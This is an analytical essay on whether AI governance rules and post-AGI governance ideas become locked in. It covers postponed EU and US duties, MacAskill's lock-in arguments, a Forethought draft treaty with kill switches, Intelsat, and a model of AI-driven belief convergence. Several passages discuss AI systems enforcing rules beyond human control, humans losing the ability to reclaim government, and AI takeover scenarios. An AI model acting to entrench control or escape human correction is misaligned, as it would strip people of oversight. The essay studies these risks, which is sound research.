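Legislators also retreated from expensive duties. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July. They postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The same amendments banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent, so European legislators were still willing to add rules.

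Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new law, signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

In both cases, the duties were easier to change because they had not yet taken effect. The kind of policy feedback that gave American health insurance its defenders had hardly had time to start. No auditors yet made a living from checking compliance, and few people had experienced any protection they might miss.

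The duties in Washington were voluntary from the beginning. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of protection. Companies are to control their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check those controls, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors ensure that problems get fixed. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Only three months earlier he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation.

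The accord may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A company without an outside auditor might find it harder to argue that it was careful, but no case has yet tested this.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, because only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

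### Cheap formats and costly promises

By December 2026 the published framework, the main legal definitions and the number 10²⁶ had all lasted, but the promise to pause had not, and governments had postponed or replaced several demanding duties before anyone had to comply. Some undemanding provisions also disappeared. The thresholds for biological models and computing clusters ended with Biden's order and did not return in the state laws, and New York dropped its $100 million condition.

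Independent audits are a partial exception in the other direction. Amendments proposed to SB 1047 in 2024 would have required them from 2028. The bill failed, but Illinois later enacted an audit requirement with the same starting year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Illinois law shows that a legislature will still vote for a costly duty, though it's not yet clear whether the duty will survive until companies have to pay for it.

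This pattern alone doesn't prove path dependence. People may keep rules simply because they cost little, even without increasing returns. New York's rewrite of its law is better evidence of a coordination effect, but it also removed some burdens on developers, so lobbying could explain part of it.

Three years is also a very short record. Two years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, hardly anyone could have known which gauges would spread in America. Harder tests of the AI rules are coming soon. California's first review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027, and a new Congress meets that month with Democratic majorities in both houses. The postponed European duties begin in December 2027 and the Illinois audits begin a month later, unless legislators change the dates again.

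## Which mechanisms would apply to ideas about post-AGI governance

The AI rules adopted between 2023 and 2026 mostly concern models that already exist or soon will. Ideas for governing a society with AGI still exist mainly in essays, so nobody can yet observe whether they last. But we can ask whether the mechanisms that kept railway gauges, pensions and the Security Council in place would also apply to these ideas, and when they would start to.

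### Why some writers expect the effects to last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows of.

An event can count as lock-in if it makes some distant outcomes much more likely than others, even if it doesn't lead to a state that people are very unlikely to leave. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, the moment it became dominant could count as lock-in even if its system of government kept changing for centuries. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime,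 and that change how good we should expect the future to be. His definition doesn't require each step to make the next more likely, so such effects need not be path dependent in the narrow sense.

MacAskill argues that past rulers were limited because they died, couldn't choose the values of the next generation, and left institutions that didn't reliably follow their wishes. He thinks AGI could remove these limits. A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI to understand and enforce the text, and build its military and police systems to obey the text and refer disputes to that AGI. It could keep copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed. As the systems learned, it could reload the original AGI to check that their goals hadn't changed, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means.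 Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

The power wouldn't need all this at the start. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each of these lengthening periods, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten, which add up to 10,230 years. If it instead has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every decade, its chance of surviving the first seven periods, or 1,270 years, is about one in 650,000. The first case requires the yearly risk to halve each time the period doubles. Better surveillance and AI advisers might reduce the risk that fast, but nobody has measured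 a decline like that.

MacAskill isn't confident that such events will occur. He roughly estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls lock-in a weak point in his argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

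### Two doubts

The economist Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 book review on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that immortality gives an agent neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, he argued, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied perfectly, but it also changes and "rots".

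Reloading the original AGI would partly answer this objection, because it could reveal that a later version had acquired different goals. But the original would have no information about events after its training. It would have to learn about them before it could apply an old text to the new world, and learning might change how it understood the text.

Hanson also doubts that one power will take over, because he is sceptical that a single AI system could rapidly outgrow everyone else. MacAskill's later essay relies less on a single ruler, because several countries could each preserve their own arrangements if defending territory became much easier than conquering it.

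Leicht raises a different doubt, about timing, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He argues that policy for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will become workable only after AGI is in wide use. Until then, the public won't care enough to support measures on the right scale, and policymakers won't know enough to design them. He thinks much of today's policy work on superintelligence will be misdirected. He would rather prepare governments for the disruption AGI will cause, by working on employment, other countries' access to AI, and officials' understanding of it.

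If he is right, most current proposals will never be implemented. But the period he describes would be a critical juncture, and a government in a hurry might adopt a plan that already exists, as Britain's did with monetarism. Leicht also says his argument doesn't cover a rapid intelligence explosion, the case that worries MacAskill most. If superintelligence followed AGI within months, governments would have little time to learn from AGI before superintelligence arrived.

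### From essay to automated enforcement

Different mechanisms might preserve an idea about post-AGI governance while it exists only on paper, after an organisation or treaty adopts it, and once AI systems enforce it.

An idea that exists only on paper is very easy to abandon. An organisation that adopts it has to hire staff, sign contracts and perhaps build data centres, and switching to a replacement would mean doing all of this again. Switching could become very easy once AI systems run the arrangement, if changing their instructions is enough, or very hard if thousands of devices were built to reject any other rules.

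Learning also gives inspectors a reason to keep a treaty, because they get better at applying it when they use it every day. AI systems could probably learn a new treaty much faster than people could. But if people stopped doing the work of government, they might lose the ability to take it back. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this danger.

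Coordination effects matter little among essayists, because they share only a vocabulary. They become important when countries trade, inspect and plan on the assumption that others will stay in the same scheme. Adaptive expectations matter most just before adoption, when governments look for the plan that others will back, as manufacturers did with VHS. They matter less once enforcement is automated, because members then have to comply whatever they expect.

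Vested interests also grow as an idea is adopted. A proposal's author has a reputation to defend, while an international organisation has contractors, host countries and members with extra votes who benefit from keeping it. Automated enforcement could make whoever controls the systems much stronger, because rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI systems might not refuse.

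An amendment rule has no force until somebody adopts it, and then it applies at once, as the UN Charter's did. Shared beliefs matter most before adoption, because an idea on paper depends on people believing in it. A law can outlast its supporters, and an automated system doesn't need supporters to keep operating. Beliefs might change more slowly after AGI. MacAskill points out that change has often come from new generations, and that people may one day live much longer or choose their successors' values.

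| Mechanism | On paper | Adopted | Enforced by AI | Condition needed | Does it hold now? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and switching costs | Almost none | Growing | Very low or very high | A replacement requires new spending | No, because nobody has built anything | Strong for pensions and railways, none for AI enforcement |
| Learning | Slight | Moderate | Moderate if people lose skills | Practice helps the old arrangement more than a new one | Only for current AI rules | Fair for keyboards, uncertain for reactors |
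| Coordination | Slight | Strong | Strong | Each member loses by leaving alone | Weakly, among American states | Strong for railways |
| Adaptive expectations | Moderate | Moderate | Slight | People can guess which option others will back | No, because no proposal is clearly ahead | Fair for video recorders |
| Vested interests | Slight | Strong | Very strong for whoever controls the systems | A group gains and can defend its gains | Partly, because AI companies already lobby | Strong for health insurance |
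| Amendment rules | None | As strict as the charter | As strict, with less room for reinterpretation | A binding text and a veto holder who prefers it | No, because no such treaty exists | Strong for the Security Council |
| Shared beliefs | Moderate | Moderate | Slight, unless AI shapes the beliefs | People need a common idea, or their careers depend on one | Only among a small group of specialists | Strong in experiments, mixed for government policy |

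Most of these conditions don't hold yet, so the ideas themselves are not locked in. The evidence also gets weaker from the first stage to the third, because history has many examples of adopted institutions but none of a treaty enforced by machines.

### One international project, from draft to enforcement

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, so readers can trace where leaving the project would become difficult. Nine founding countries would develop AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be for all countries "in good standing", and later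 members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be allocated by shareholding, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

This is currently a work in progress. Its author thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong and doesn't plan to pursue the research further. Anyone is free to ignore it or write a better version.

That would change with ratification. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them. To pass one, it would need almost 15 percentage points from others, and the other eight founders would have just enough votes between them. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so any four could block one, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

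The omission could let the United States amend the treaty alone. Suppose companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the two-thirds rule counted only shares that carry votes. The United States would then have 52 of the 78 remaining votes, exactly two-thirds. Adding a sentence could correct this today, but after ratification the United States could veto the correction.

A member could leave the organisation without losing much, as long as it didn't train large models. It would lose its vote and the right to buy the most advanced chips, but it could remain in good standing and keep some access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and the right to trade in AI products. It would lose much more by starting a rival project, because a country that trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission would lose its good standing and with it all AI-related trade.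 Nor could it take the existing models, because each founder would hold only part of the encrypted files and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

This penalty would grow with the importance of AI to the economy. Suppose that running its own project is worth 4 per cent of national income a year to a member, and that AI-related trade is worth 1 per cent at first and doubles every two years. Leaving would be worthwhile for the first four years, but after six the member would lose trade worth 8 per cent to gain 4. Staying would become more attractive each year without any change in the treaty, as with a young pay-as-you-go pension. This is path dependence in the narrow sense, and exit could become too expensive before AI systems enforce anything, possibly even before AGI.

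The draft leaves enforcement to the members' votes. MacAskill's essay describes a possible next stage in which AI systems would monitor training and eventually prevent violations. If these systems only reported violations, a member could still leave and accept the penalty. The member would lose that choice once the systems controlled what it needed in order to leave, such as its data centres or armed forces.

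Forethought proposes that all the founders have access to "kill switches" in the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. The switches would also preserve a way to exit the arrangement, provided that people could operate them without the AI's cooperation. But if each founder could use one alone, any founder could threaten to shut down the whole project, which would amount to a veto that isn't in the voting rules.

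Automated enforcement might also prevent the informal changes that have made strict charters bearable. A system that applied the UN Charter literally would have rejected the Security Council's practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Designers could build a system that accepts court rulings and new customs, but they would have to decide in advance whose interpretation counts.

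### Intelsat's temporary agreement

The draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The treaty's model is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 under interim agreements.

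Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9. A starting share of about 61 per cent would give roughly the reported minimum, so 60.1 may be a misprint for 61.0.

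Either way, the United States could block any decision. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

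The interim agreements required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Talks began in 1969 and took three conferences, and Japan and Australia supplied a compromise. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. Under them the United States, the dominant founder, gave up its majority and accepted a 40 per cent cap on its share. COMSAT, the private company it had set up to run the system, lost that valuable role after a transition that lasted until 1979. The agreements also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

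One reason was that everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans cared most about controlling the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, but they still tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

Members of an AGI project might expect the opposite. If the leading country's advantage is likely to grow, its allies will be weaker when the interim period ends, so they should want permanent guarantees at the start, while the leader would prefer to wait. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might not make the same trade if it expected its dominance to increase. The draft AGI treaty also doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the old terms continued, a country that benefited from them could delay,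 much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have become expensive.

Intelsat also shows that a temporary agreement can have lasting effects. The United States used its early influence to get Intelsat to choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on Earth. The telephone company AT&T had planned a system of lower satellites that would have served mainly rich countries. Members could renegotiate the votes in 1971, but by then the kind of network the Americans wanted was already working. For an AGI project, the equivalent might be the first set of goals that members agree to give the AI.

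### How AI could change the mechanisms

Cheaper intellectual work should lower many switching costs. An AI system could redraft thousands of contracts to fit a new law, rewrite the software that applied the old one and help officials learn what had changed. Typists needed about 100 hours to get used to the Dvorak keyboard, whereas a developer might give every copy of an AI model new instructions in an afternoon. Rapid economic growth would also make old obligations easier to meet. A pension debt equal to three years of total wages would shrink to about four months' worth if total wages grew ninefold and the promised pensions stayed the same.

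This argument is untested because no institution has yet gone through such a change. It also applies mainly to people with the authority to make a switch. Easier redrafting wouldn't have persuaded China to give up its veto, and it wouldn't help citizens whose government controlled the AI. AI could make change easier for the people who direct it and harder for everyone else.

AI might also affect what people want to change. Models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and developers train new models on what those people then write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with one AI and N − 1 users who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The users collect their own evidence and tell the AI what they believe. The AI gives each belief a weight λ₁ and announces a combined view, and each user gives that view a weight λ₂. The users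 treat it as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions.

If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each user's confidence rises by λ₂, which in turn raises the AI's confidence by another (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is less than 1, the feedback shrinks with each round and everyone eventually approaches the truth. At 0.9, however, the original unit ends up counting about ten times, so people become much too confident along the way. If the product is more than 1, the feedback grows until it outweighs new evidence, and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough for this to happen.

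Qiu and colleagues assume in their model that trust doesn't depend on group size, though they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also note that fact-checking or an AI's independent knowledge could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all running on the same small language model, debated four topics taken from an online forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and on every topic their views gathered near one extreme. But their instructions set how far they trusted the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

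The evidence from real users is mixed. It comes from about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave free access to ChatGPT models. On the main measure, the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 and widened for GPT-3.5. This measure turned downwards after each of the three model updates that the researchers could test. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. Even a clear result would show only that people were discussing a narrower range of things, not that they had become less willing to change their minds.

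### What it costs to keep options open

The simplest way to keep a rule from outlasting its usefulness is to give it an expiry date. But an expiry date can also end an arrangement that most legislators want to keep, as happened with the extra American health insurance subsidies in 2025.

Suppose a rule brings a gain of 10 a year if it suits the conditions after AGI and a loss of 10 a year if it doesn't, and that people can tell which after five years. If the rule has a 60 per cent chance of being right, keeping it for 30 years regardless has an expected value of 60. Now suppose it expires after five years unless legislators renew it, that the review brings a one-off loss of 5, and that they never renew a bad rule. The expected value is then 5 + 150r, where r is their chance of renewing a good one. Expiry is better if r is above 37 per cent. For a rule with a 90 per cent chance of being right,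 r would have to exceed 91 per cent. Expiry dates therefore make sense for doubtful rules, and most detailed ideas about post-AGI government are doubtful. They are a poor choice for basic protections that a temporary majority might want to let lapse.

Governments could also postpone most binding rules and prepare to make better ones. *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, recommends this strategy and would have governments collect information from AI companies, test models, protect whistleblowers and hire experts now. Winter and Bullock think regulation is more path dependent than people expect. They point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken federal law could be very hard to correct.

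Where rules are necessary, Winter and Bullock want regulators to be able to update their definitions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. Winter and Bullock also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when something specific happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

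They are willing to spend almost any amount of public money on this because even a small chance of improving the transition to such powerful AI would justify the cost. They take the political risks more seriously. A government with new powers may use them too soon, and agencies that can change rules quickly are less accountable than legislatures. Officials could also use their greater capacity to entrench themselves, which is why the essay doesn't recommend wider emergency powers. It suggests letting governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That would limit officials who break the law, but not a government that can change the law to suit itself.

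Delay also lets other arrangements become entrenched. While governments prepare, companies choose the goals of their models, customers build businesses around those models, and both gain a stake in keeping things as they are. Incompatible railway gauges spread across America during a similar delay. Waiting is most useful if a government can also prevent the choices that would be hardest to reverse, which requires some binding rules.

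Preventing those choices may require an institution that is itself hard to remove. MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox" in his earlier book, arguing that people would need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to restrain competition and protect a long period of reflection could become the permanent ruler that MacAskill feared. A treaty with an expiry date has a smaller version of this problem. If the expiry clause is as easy to amend as the other clauses, those who benefit from the treaty may extend it, so the expiry clause has to be harder to change than the rest.
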